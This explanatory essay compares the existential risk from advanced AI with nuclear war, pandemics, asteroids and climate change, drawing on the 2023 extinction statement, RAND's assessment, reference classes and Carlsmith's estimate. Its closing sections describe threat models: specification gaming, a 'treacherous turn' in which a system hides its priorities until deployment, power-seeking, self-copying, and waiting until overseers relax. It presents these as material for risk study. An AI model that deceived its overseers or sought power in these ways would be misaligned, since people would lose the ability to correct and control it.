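# Does advanced AI pose an existential risk comparable to nuclear war, pandemics and other civilisational threats, and what must company boards do about it?

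## What the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics claims

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers believe that advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or surpasses the best humans across most cognitive tasks, could one day end humanity. Others regard this as speculation that distracts from the harm AI already does. Because no such catastrophe has happened, much of the argument relies on comparisons with dangers that governments already plan for, chiefly nuclear war and pandemics.

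The best-known version of the comparison is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published with a list of signatories on 30 May 2023. The full statement is one sentence of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ..."

Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of three leading AI companies, all signed. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, did not sign, and neither did Meta's other leaders. Some signatories came from fields concerned with the other threats, such as Angela Kane,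 a former United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and the climate scientist Alan Robock.

The organisers deliberately kept the text short. Two months earlier, more than 1,000 people, few of them from the leading laboratories, had signed a longer letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the specific dangers and the remedies, and that a long list of interventions would have weakened the message. He also wanted to correct the impression that only a handful of people in the field were worried, because many had privately told him they were. David Krueger, the machine-learning professor who initiated the statement, later told Canadian members of parliament that extinction had been a taboo subject for most of his career and that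 researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it. The statement was meant to make the concern visible, but it gives no argument for it and no estimate of how large the risk is, and it commits nobody to a policy. A later statement was much more definite. According to The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, more than 2,000 people, including Hinton and Bengio, urged a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

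Critics quickly asked what the executives stood to gain. In the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz recalled that social media companies had once asked for regulation and so gained a say when legislators wrote the rules. The newspaper's own technology columnist, Brian Merchant, had argued in March that apocalyptic talk about the power of AI was good marketing for a man in Altman's position. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) suggested that the letter's lack of detail had probably helped persuade Altman and Amodei to sign, since they could play up the power of their technology without limiting their own options. VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate* records that later that year Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain,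 accused big technology companies of "lying" about the risk to shut down competition.

This charge has some merit. The executives gave up very little by signing, and Altman had that same month spoken in favour of government licences for the makers of large models, a rule that established firms could probably meet more easily than newcomers. But the charge does not apply to a disarmament official or a climate scientist with no AI product to sell. Hinton replied to Ng, in a post that Business Insider quotes, that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. Even LeCun, who thought the worried executives wrong and rather full of themselves, accepted that some of them meant it. His employer, Meta, also had an interest, since it was releasing its models openly and stood to lose from strict rules. It seems reasonable to give the executives' signatures little weight as evidence,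 but that does not settle whether the risk is real.

### Extinction, existential risk and global catastrophe

The signatories chose "extinction risk", the risk that every human dies, which is the narrowest of three terms often used interchangeably in this debate. However, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) note in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Department of Homeland Security, that some researchers treat humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will eventually die out anyway, at the latest with the heat death of the universe, so what we should fear is premature extinction.

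Existential risk covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Willis and colleagues trace this usage to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and take two examples of survivable existential catastrophes from the philosopher Toby Ord: an environment so damaged that the survivors can never rebuild civilisation, and a totalitarian regime that rules the whole world with no way out. Congress defined the term more narrowly in the U.S. Code, limiting it to outcomes that end in human extinction, so a permanent world dictatorship that people survived would not count.

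A global catastrophe is an event that does serious harm worldwide, but there is no agreed threshold for how much harm. A paper for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, quoted by Willis and colleagues, sets it at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. Forecasting studies often set it at the death of more than 10% of people within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. The influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 killed tens of millions of people, usually estimated at 3 to 6% of the world's population, so it was a global catastrophe by the first threshold but not by the second. It came nowhere near ending the species, and civilisation recovered.

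Every probability in the debate depends on which of these thresholds it refers to. Anything that kills everyone also kills at least 10% of people, so a person's probability for catastrophe cannot be lower than their probability for extinction over the same period, and it may be many times higher.

### Four meanings of "comparable"

Someone who calls the risk from AI comparable to that of nuclear war may mean that the two are about equally probable, that they would be about equally severe, that they deserve about the same attention from governments and the public, or that the evidence for them is about equally good. People often treat these four claims as one, although none of them follows from another.

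The 2023 signatories explicitly made only the claim about attention. Calling something a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war is a judgment about what the world should work on. They gave no probabilities and cited no evidence. On severity, they named extinction as the outcome to prevent from AI, but they described pandemics and nuclear war as "societal-scale risks", a label loose enough to fit a pandemic that kills one person in a thousand. They also assumed that some risk of extinction from AI exists and is large enough to be worth reducing.

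The publicity went further than the statement itself. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) was headlined "Top AI Scientists Warn: Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which most readers would take as a claim about probability or severity. Later in the release, Hendrycks asked for "the same level of effort" that the world had put into nuclear risk, which, like the statement, is a claim about how much attention the risk should get.

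At least one signatory had overlooked the significance of the word "extinction". Two days after the statement came out, Bruce Schneier, who writes about computer security, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had signed because he would put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI in the same category, and because the world could surely spend as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics, which he called a very low bar. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that AI is likely to kill everyone, signed the same statement. He told Sullivan, in *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?*, that it sounds true whether one thinks the problem is more or less under control or expects everyone to die by default. The number of signatures therefore doesn't show how probable the signatories think extinction is.

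Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, accept that recent advances may have made it more likely that a future AI system wipes out humanity. But they reject making this a global priority, because a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. When they wrote, the COVID-19 pandemic was still going on and the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, while most signatories, they believed, thought runaway AI would need a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argue that if the signatories really thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies among them should have shut down their data centres at once. Otherwise, they argue, harms already under way, such as growing inequality and governments' use of AI to curb freedom, should come first.

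That argument depends heavily on its premise about timing and on the assumption that a distant danger can wait. Krueger told the Canadian parliamentarians that superintelligent AI was about five years away unless someone intervened, and that an international agreement to prevent it would take time. Hendrycks made a similar point in the press release, recalling that the public was not thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. If preparation takes longer than the warning allows, waiting until the danger is urgent means starting too late. Still, Lazar and his co-authors are right that severity alone does not justify giving a danger equal priority. Its priority also depends on how probable it is, how soon it could come and whether anything done now would help.

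Part of their worry, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, can be tested experimentally. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, they report that the catastrophic headlines raised fear of catastrophe, but that people remained more worried about problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs. The experiments did not test how legislators divide their time and money, where a trade-off seems more likely. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) suggest in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that the extinction message has itself won little attention. They argue that it has failed to produce sustained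 public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

The comparison is weakest on evidence. Willis and colleagues reviewed six threats and judged the consequences, likelihood and quality of evidence separately for each. Their findings on the three threats named in the 2023 statement were as follows.

| Threat | Most significant consequences | Likelihood | Evidence |
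|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Worsens other catastrophic risks, including nuclear war and pandemics; could destabilise institutions and infrastructure; could disempower humans | Deeply uncertain; depends on human decisions about safety and use | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling |
| Nuclear war | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths and billions of indirect ones; ecological damage could lead to extinction | Estimates for this century run from negligible to above 80% | Good on direct effects; weaker on indirect effects, though better than for many other threats |
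| Pandemics | Mass death and illness; economic and social disruption | Human behaviour raises it, while scientific progress could reduce the severity | Strong that natural pandemics will increase; little on laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens |

The evidence about what would happen is much weaker for AI than for nuclear war, but the gap is considerably narrower on how likely each is. An estimate that runs from negligible to above 80% is too wide to be much use. Natural and engineered pandemics are also quite different cases, because the evidence on engineered pathogens is nearly as thin as the evidence on AI. Willis and colleagues list making the other threats worse as the first consequence of AI, so some of the risk from AI would arrive as a pandemic or a nuclear war. Ranking the three separately counts that part twice unless it is assigned to one of them.

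### How AI might cause a catastrophe

Researchers have not agreed on a list of routes to an AI catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews earlier schemes that sort the dangers, for example, by who is accountable or by whether they arise before or after a system goes into use. Most proposed routes involve one of four mechanisms, which can combine.

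One pathway is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm on a vast scale. Bova reports in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* that Hendrycks included biological weapons deadlier than natural pandemics when he listed the pathways for a journalist.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or redirect an AI system. In Krueger's version, developers can only approximately set their systems' goals, and a small error might lead a superintelligent system to take the resources people need to survive and use them for its own ends.

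Accidents under competition happen when companies or armies, afraid of falling behind, hand important tasks to systems they have not tested well enough. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) lists AI in military decision-making among five major risks, alongside climate change and weapons of mass destruction.

The last possibility is a gradual loss of human influence, with no single moment of disaster. People would hand over first their jobs and then political decisions to AI systems that act too fast for anyone to follow. Krueger expects this even if the companies do not quickly lose control of their systems.

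Lazar and colleagues think that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do any given harm much earlier than a rogue AI could. If they are right, misuse is the first route to worry about, though it may not be the one most likely to kill everybody. Gradual loss of human influence fits the comparison awkwardly. It could be permanent, and therefore existential, while everyone stays alive, so the 2023 statement, read literally, does not cover it.

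### Why company boards come into it

A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, make the most capable AI models, whereas governments own the world's nuclear weapons and nobody owns a natural pandemic. The companies' managers decide how large a model to train, how long to test it and whether to release it. Roose remarked that it was unusual for the executives who signed in 2023 to warn of grave risks from a technology that many of them were racing to build before their competitors did.

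Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the statement in their own names, and their signatures did not bind the companies they ran. A chief executive answers to a board of directors, which can approve or reject the chief executive's plans and appoint a replacement. For Google DeepMind, the top board is that of its parent company, Alphabet. Directors answer for the company's conduct under company law, which requires care and loyalty towards the company but is much less clear about what directors owe to everyone else. Many more boards have a smaller role, because their companies don't build advanced AI but now depend on companies that do.

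## Historical records and physical models: how the other threats are measured

Researchers measure the other threats in roughly three ways. They count past events, if there have been enough of them. They build physical models to study effects nobody has seen at full scale, such as the climate after a large nuclear war. Where a disaster depends on human decisions, they look at near misses. Most estimates mix these methods. Researchers can know a lot about how bad an event would be but very little about how likely it is, and nuclear war is the clearest case.

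### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

A frequency record usually gives an average interval of N years between events. If the events come at random and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − e^(−100/N), where e is about 2.718. When N is much larger than 100, this is very nearly 100/N. Supereruptions are volcanic explosions that leave about 1,000 cubic kilometres of deposits or more. Willis and colleagues estimate the interval between them at roughly 15,000 years, so the chance of one in the next hundred years is about 0.7%.

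The table applies the formula to that figure and to their asteroid intervals. The last row uses an interval from the asteroid survey Spacewatch for an object about ten kilometres across. An object of that size struck Chicxulub in Mexico 66 million years ago, at the time of the last great mass extinction.

| Event | Average interval | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid of about 30 metres (could devastate a city) | 100 years | 63% |
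| Supereruption | 15,000 years | 1 in 150 |
| Asteroid of about 300 metres (could devastate a country) | 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000 |
| Asteroid of about 3 kilometres (global devastation) | 10 million years | 1 in 100,000 |
| Asteroid of about 10 kilometres | 100 million years | 1 in 1 million |

The interval between supereruptions is more uncertain than it appears. Geologists have identified 47 supereruptions, but there must have been more, because deposits are lost to erosion and burial. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) list two published estimates of the interval, 1.1 million years (from 2004) and 17,000 years (from 2018). The later estimate implies that eruptions of this size are about 65 times more frequent than the earlier one does.

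Asteroid estimates have improved much more, because astronomers can look for the asteroids themselves. In 1998, when Congress ordered NASA to search for those larger than one kilometre, astronomers knew of about 200, or roughly 20% of the total, according to Astronomy (2025). NASA now counts 874, with an estimated 50 still to find. An asteroid of at least this size hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, which would mean a chance of 1 in 5,000 per century if we knew nothing about where they were. But none of those found so far is a current threat, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from the roughly 5% not yet found, and the chance falls about twentyfold, to around 1 in 90,000. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review by ÓhÉigeartaigh, reports a similar figure of 1 in 120,000 for the coming century.

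Most of these events would leave survivors. A ten-kilometre asteroid might kill everyone, though some researchers think a few populations would live through it. A supereruption would cause worldwide damage by putting sulphur gases into the stratosphere, which would cool the climate for years. The Toba eruption in Indonesia 74,000 years ago is unlikely to have nearly wiped out humanity, although scientists once thought it had. Later evidence shows that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most great apes show no sign of a population collapse at the time. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that volcanologists doubt whether any single eruption could cause human extinction.

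### The limit set by humanity's survival so far

Adding up the known natural hazards leaves out any that nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is a constant r, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−rT). At a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so a risk that high is very hard to reconcile with our survival. At a risk of 1 in 200,000 a year, the chance would be 37%, so our survival does not rule out a risk of that size.

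To turn this into an upper limit on the annual risk, one has to choose the lowest probability of surviving so long that one will accept as plausible. With a cut-off of one in ten, e^(−rT) = 0.1 gives r = 2.3/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year (roughly 0.1% per century). A stricter cut-off of one in a million gives a limit of about 1 in 14,000 a year. If the count starts instead from the emergence of the genus *Homo* about two million years ago, the one-in-ten cut-off gives a limit of 1 in 870,000 a year. These are all upper limits, and the true risk could be far lower.

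Survivorship bias could make this limit too low. Only a species that has survived can study its own record, so we would find a long past behind us even if the risk had been high. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this by assuming that a species must pass some step, such as language or science, before it can make the calculation. If that step could come at any time, the limit rises by less than a factor of two, however slow the step usually is. This is because, in a very dangerous world, the few species to reach the step would mostly have reached it early and would see a short past. The bias becomes severe only if the step almost never comes early, which they find implausible, partly because modern human behaviour appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before it spread through Europe and western Asia.

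Their limit is also consistent with other records. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

The limit's main weakness is that it only covers dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk, so 200,000 years of human survival offer no reassurance about nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the risk researcher Seth Baum's objection that the limit also ignores how an old hazard might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept part of this objection, and note that a minor asteroid impact could be mistaken for a nuclear attack and provoke retaliation.

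### Pandemics

Pandemics have a long history, but even the best-known cases are hard to measure. Estimates of deaths in the 1918 influenza pandemic range from 17.4 million to 100 million. Under the formula above, one pandemic on that scale in about a century would suggest a 63% chance of another in the next hundred years. However, a rate based on a single event could easily be several times too high or too low.

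Extinction is much harder for a natural disease to cause, because the disease would have to reach nearly everyone on Earth and then kill or sterilise almost all of them. Epidemics that European colonists brought to the Americas killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population, but some people survived. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that shows how a natural disease could cause extinction by itself, although he thinks disease could contribute to it alongside other disasters.

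Engineered pathogens could be worse than any natural one, and estimates of the risk vary widely. One method fits a power law (a curve on which larger attacks become rarer in a regular way) to recorded biological attacks and extends it to an attack that kills eight billion people. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, applies this method to figures from the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, and gets a chance of about 1 in 90,000 per terrorist attack. At an average of one attack a year, that is about 0.1% per century. Toby Ord's judgement is 1 in 30 for the coming century, about thirty times higher.

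Neither figure is well supported. Both depend on extending a curve from attacks that killed few people to one that would kill billions, and the curve may not keep its shape over that range. Future biotechnology may also create dangers that records of past attacks could not reveal. In 2024, for example, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. They feared that such bacteria could escape both predators and the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

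### Nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that is only weak evidence that the risk is low. By the survival formula, with the one-in-ten cut-off, 81 years without a nuclear attack rules out only yearly risks above about 2.8%. A yearly risk just below that would still make a nuclear war more likely than not within 25 years.

Researchers therefore turn to near misses. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported five incoming missiles, according to Slashdot's *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely*. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles.

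The mathematician Martin Hellman used probabilistic risk assessment, an engineering technique that breaks an accident into steps and estimates the chance of each. He put the chance of nuclear war at about 1% a year, with a range from 0.3% to 3%. Over a century, that range becomes 26% to 95%. But the method requires someone to guess how likely each near miss was to escalate. Petrov's case might show that only luck prevented a war, or that people in such posts tend to be careful. Willis and colleagues say that nobody can know the true probability of nuclear war.

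Physical models work better for estimating the consequences. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere and blocks sunlight for years. Crops fail, and most of the deaths come from famine. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2022 study by Xia and colleagues, who estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people and one between Russia and the United States more than five billion. In 2019, Reisner and colleagues had found a much milder effect because they modelled less soot and less spread. The teams disagree about how much smoke would form and where it would go, and the estimates of lost sunlight, crop failure and deaths all depend on that.

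Even the worst of these estimates leaves billions alive. Willis and colleagues judge that a war with existing or foreseeable arsenals is unlikely to cause extinction, though they do not think extinction by nuclear weapons is physically impossible. The physicist Bernard Feld calculated in 1976 that a ground-level explosion with a fission yield of one megaton would spread lethal fallout over about 2,500 square kilometres. Fallout from about 60,000 such explosions would cover all the land on Earth. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, but most had yields far below a megaton, and about 12,500 warheads remained in 2023.

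The probability that war causes extinction is the chance of war multiplied by the chance that a war kills everyone. The evidence for the second number is very weak, so estimates vary. Freitas-Groff quotes an estimate by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong that amounts to 0.005% per century for extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, while Willis and colleagues list a survey estimate of 1% for extinction alone before 2100.

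### Climate change

Climate scientists can calculate warming from physical measurements and check their models against recorded temperatures. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change now gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, which is narrower than its earlier range. Willis and colleagues consider a rise of 2°C likely and expect it to be catastrophic for some regions but not globally. They put the probability of a rise of more than 4°C at less than 1%.

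The models are less reliable for tipping points, beyond which warming would cause further warming. In one study, very high concentrations of carbon dioxide broke up low-lying clouds and added 8°C, though the researchers stressed how uncertain this was. It is also hard to model how societies would respond to crop failures and migration. There is no agreed threshold for a climate catastrophe. In *Global Existential Risks*, Pielke quotes Willis and colleagues on one report that set it at the death of a quarter of the world's population, or about two billion people. He reads Willis and colleagues' assessment as rejecting a catastrophic risk to health from climate change, even over a century.

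Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both conclude that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low. Luke Kemp and colleagues reply that researchers have left the worst cases "dangerously unexplored", and that climate change could make other threats worse. These positions are compatible because Ord and MacAskill's conclusion is about warming on its own.

### RAND's comparison of six threats

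Willis and colleagues examined all five of these threats together with AI. Congress had called for the assessment, with a 30-year horizon, in a 2022 law. They searched research databases for unclassified studies and asked the same questions about every threat, rather than building new models or asking a panel of experts for probabilities. As well as deaths, they considered damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of basic human capabilities, because an event that killed relatively few people might still destroy organised society.

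They chose not to make probabilities their main result. For several threats, the evidence was so sparse that they would have had little confidence in any estimate, including one from structured questioning of experts. They also thought the six threats arose from such different processes that comparing them mainly by probability would hide more than it revealed. Their decision is a reason for caution about ranking AI against nuclear war by probability, since a government had commissioned them to compare the two.

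Willis and colleagues compared the quality of the evidence for each threat. In their summaries, it is strongest for asteroids, where scientists can study both old craters and present orbits. It is mixed for supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war, and weakest for engineered pandemics and AI. They had low confidence in anyone's understanding of how a catastrophe of any kind would lead to the collapse of civilisation or extinction.

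They expected AI to do harm mainly through the other threats because, unlike a bomb or a virus, it has no physical effect of its own. They found no compelling evidence that AI could take over from humans within 30 years, and called the likelihood over a century unknowable. They also asked what an AI system beyond human control would have to do to cause a catastrophe, but found only thought experiments. RAND took up that question in a separate study in 2025.

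Willis and colleagues published that verdict in 2024, and it deserves less weight now because AI systems have since become far more capable. The verdict also reflected a lack of evidence, and they warn that low confidence in an estimate does not mean a low probability.

### What base rate could serve for AI?

Good forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened, and then adjust it for the case at hand. AI has almost no record from which to calculate one. Even five years of advanced AI without a catastrophe would rule out only yearly risks above about 37%, the level at which there would be a one-in-ten chance of getting through five years without one.

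The alternative is to use the record of something similar, known as a reference class. Freitas-Groff collected several for the arrival of superhuman AI, in what he calls a rough, non-academic exercise. The table gives his figures for a 50-year period. He weighted the averages by how informative he thought each component was.

| Reference class | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Other proposed causes of human extinction | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |
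| Incidents with existing AI systems, extended to eight billion deaths | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and medicines | almost 0 to 59% | 2.3% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Extinctions after a newly capable species arrives | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |

The lowest figures come from treating AI as one of many things that people fear could end humanity, like asteroids, exploding stars or biological attacks. One past fear was that a new American particle collider would destroy the Earth. When physicists assessed it around 2000, their estimates of the chance ranged from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in 50 million. They could point out that cosmic rays constantly collide at much higher energies without doing any harm. There is no comparable natural evidence about superhuman AI. Freitas-Groff also thinks figures based on this comparison are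 probably too low, because an asteroid does not try to kill anyone, whereas an AI system pursuing a goal might deal with survivors who got in its way.

The highest figures come from what humans did to other animals. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out soon after people arrived. Taken directly, this gives a 50% chance of extinction for a species that meets a more intelligent one. But humans are only one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average across great apes is about 6%. Across the roughly 450 species of primate, it is about 0.1%. The estimate therefore varies by a factor of up to 450, depending on how many species one counts as intelligent newcomers.

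This class is closest to people's worry that humans will no longer be the most capable beings on the planet, and Freitas-Groff gives it the most weight. However, hunting and disease may have little to do with how an AI system would cause harm. People also design AI systems and can test them, whereas mammoths had no influence over how humans developed.

New technologies might seem the most natural comparison, and no invention has yet caused human extinction. To avoid concluding that the risk is zero, Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical method that starts the count at half an extinction and half a harmless invention. After n harmless inventions, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is 0.5/(n + 1). If ten past inventions looked threatening but proved harmless, the estimate is 4.5%; if a hundred did, it is 0.5%. The estimate depends almost entirely on the starting assumption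 and on which inventions one thinks looked threatening at the time. Survivorship bias applies here too, since nobody would be around to record an invention that caused extinction.

Combining the classes doesn't remove the problem. Freitas-Groff's combined answers for extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and the averaging method alone changes the result more than a hundredfold. An ordinary weighted average gives about 4% because the few high figures dominate it, while a geometric average, which is more sensitive to very small figures, gives about 0.03%.

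Critics call this kind of exercise "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep choosing the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that it at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. That is a fair defence, and his range does make it harder to dismiss the risk as zero or to treat doom as the default. But whether advanced AI is more like a new species or another invention depends on whether it would pursue goals of its own and whether people could still stop it, and settling those questions requires an argument about how such systems work.

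## Theoretical arguments that AI could end human control

Nobody has seen an AI system take control away from humanity, so the case that one might do so is an argument about how very capable systems would behave. Its proponents word it differently, but most versions make five claims:

1. People will build AI systems more capable than themselves.
2. These systems will pursue goals.
3. Their goals may differ from what people want.
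4. Power helps with almost any goal, so the systems will have a reason to seek it.
5. People may fail to notice this, or fail to stop it in time.

This route to catastrophe needs all five, so a sceptic has to reject only one of them.

### The reasons behind the five claims

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote one of the most detailed versions of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He begins by comparing brains with computers. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern chip runs about two billion cycles in the same time. A supercomputer can also fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. These differences make it unlikely that human ability is the upper limit, though they don't prove that anyone will work out how to build a machine that plans or persuades better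 than people do. In *The Problem*, an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger and colleagues (2025) point to the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest.

Progress could speed up sharply if AI systems did AI research themselves. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people needed to make. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of this "intelligence explosion" may already be visible, because AI coding agents are now crucial to AI engineering. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, though a fast one would leave less time to learn from early failures.

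Many people doubt that a computer program could want anything. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls making this objection to Yudkowsky in an unpublished conversation recorded in January 2025. His main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us all, and he doubted that it had any. He now calls his arguments from then "layer-1", meaning objections that come to mind at once and that people who know the subject answered long ago. He thinks critics are free to reject those answers but have to know them first. The philosopher Maarten Boudry is still sceptical, and in *What Does AI Want?* he answers "nothing much".

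One reply is that the argument does not require AI to feel desires. Carlsmith asks only whether a system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans for achieving an objective, or acts enough like it does that we can predict its behaviour by assuming so. The chess program AlphaZero plans in this sense, while a thermostat doesn't. Carlsmith thought companies would probably build planners for work in the wider world, but he took seriously the possibility that specialised tools that make no plans would do most of that work, as they can in translation.

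The evidence now favours him on this point. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describe how AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, became able during 2025 to do programming work that takes a person hours. Companies clearly want such systems. But an agent can plan well during a task and have no aim once it ends, so the spread of agents does not show that they have lasting goals of their own.

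A modern AI system can end up with the wrong goals because developers do not write its goals directly. They train it to score well on something they can measure, and it may learn to do that in ways they never intended. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) use "specification gaming" for cases where a system satisfies its instructions but violates their purpose. They also describe a "treacherous turn", in which a system appears aligned during training but shows different priorities once it is in use and capable enough. Ordinary tests might miss this, because a deceptive system would pass them as a safe one would. Carlsmith thinks such deception is possible but requires fairly specific conditions. The system would have to care about what happens after its release, and its developers would have to miss the deception even though they were looking for it.

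An AI might seek power without hating anyone. Altman, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thought it more probable that an AI "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes us out while pursuing something else. Money, computing power and continued operation are useful for most purposes, so systems with very different goals might all seek them. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* illustrates this with one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could in principle settle for red cubes, but each has a reason to control all the materials. Goals that are easy to satisfy or that concern only the near future can be exceptions. A system that only has to book a flight gains little from more power, so the argument is strongest for ambitious, long-term goals.

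People might fail to stop such a system because careful companies fall behind careless ones when a safe design costs more or works less well. Rendall and his co-authors expect a race between the United States and China to have the same effect on countries. Carlsmith adds that a misaligned system might behave well for years after its release, until open resistance was worth the risk. But he also notes that several countries cut back nuclear power after accidents, and that scientists have largely refrained from cloning humans. Serious AI failures could likewise lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, as long as the early failures were small enough to survive and similar enough to later ones for people to learn from them.

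### How AI differs from a bomb or a virus

Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking AI system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does nothing to prevent people from cleaning it up. Pathogens are more like such a system, since they reproduce and can evolve resistance to drugs, but a virus can't foresee a vaccination campaign and plan around it. An AI system with the abilities the argument assumes could adapt deliberately. It might copy itself to other computers, pay or deceive people to get their help, or wait until its overseers relaxed.

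A good safety record is therefore weaker evidence for AI than for a threat that does not adapt. A safeguard that has held against many AI systems may still fail against a more capable one that can work out how the safeguard operates, whereas an asteroid that astronomers have ruled out as a threat stays ruled out. Nuclear war is the nearest parallel, because governments also respond to each other's defences. But governments can deter each other by threatening to retaliate, and Carlsmith points out that an AI system may have no "return address" to retaliate against. However, people can test an AI system before release, which they cannot do with a hostile government.

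### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith also turned the argument into a calculation. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with more power. Each probability in the table assumes that all the claims above it are true.

| Claim | Probability | Product so far |
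|---|---|---|
| By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
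| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product, about 5%, was his estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070. It is not an estimate of extinction. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the separate steps.

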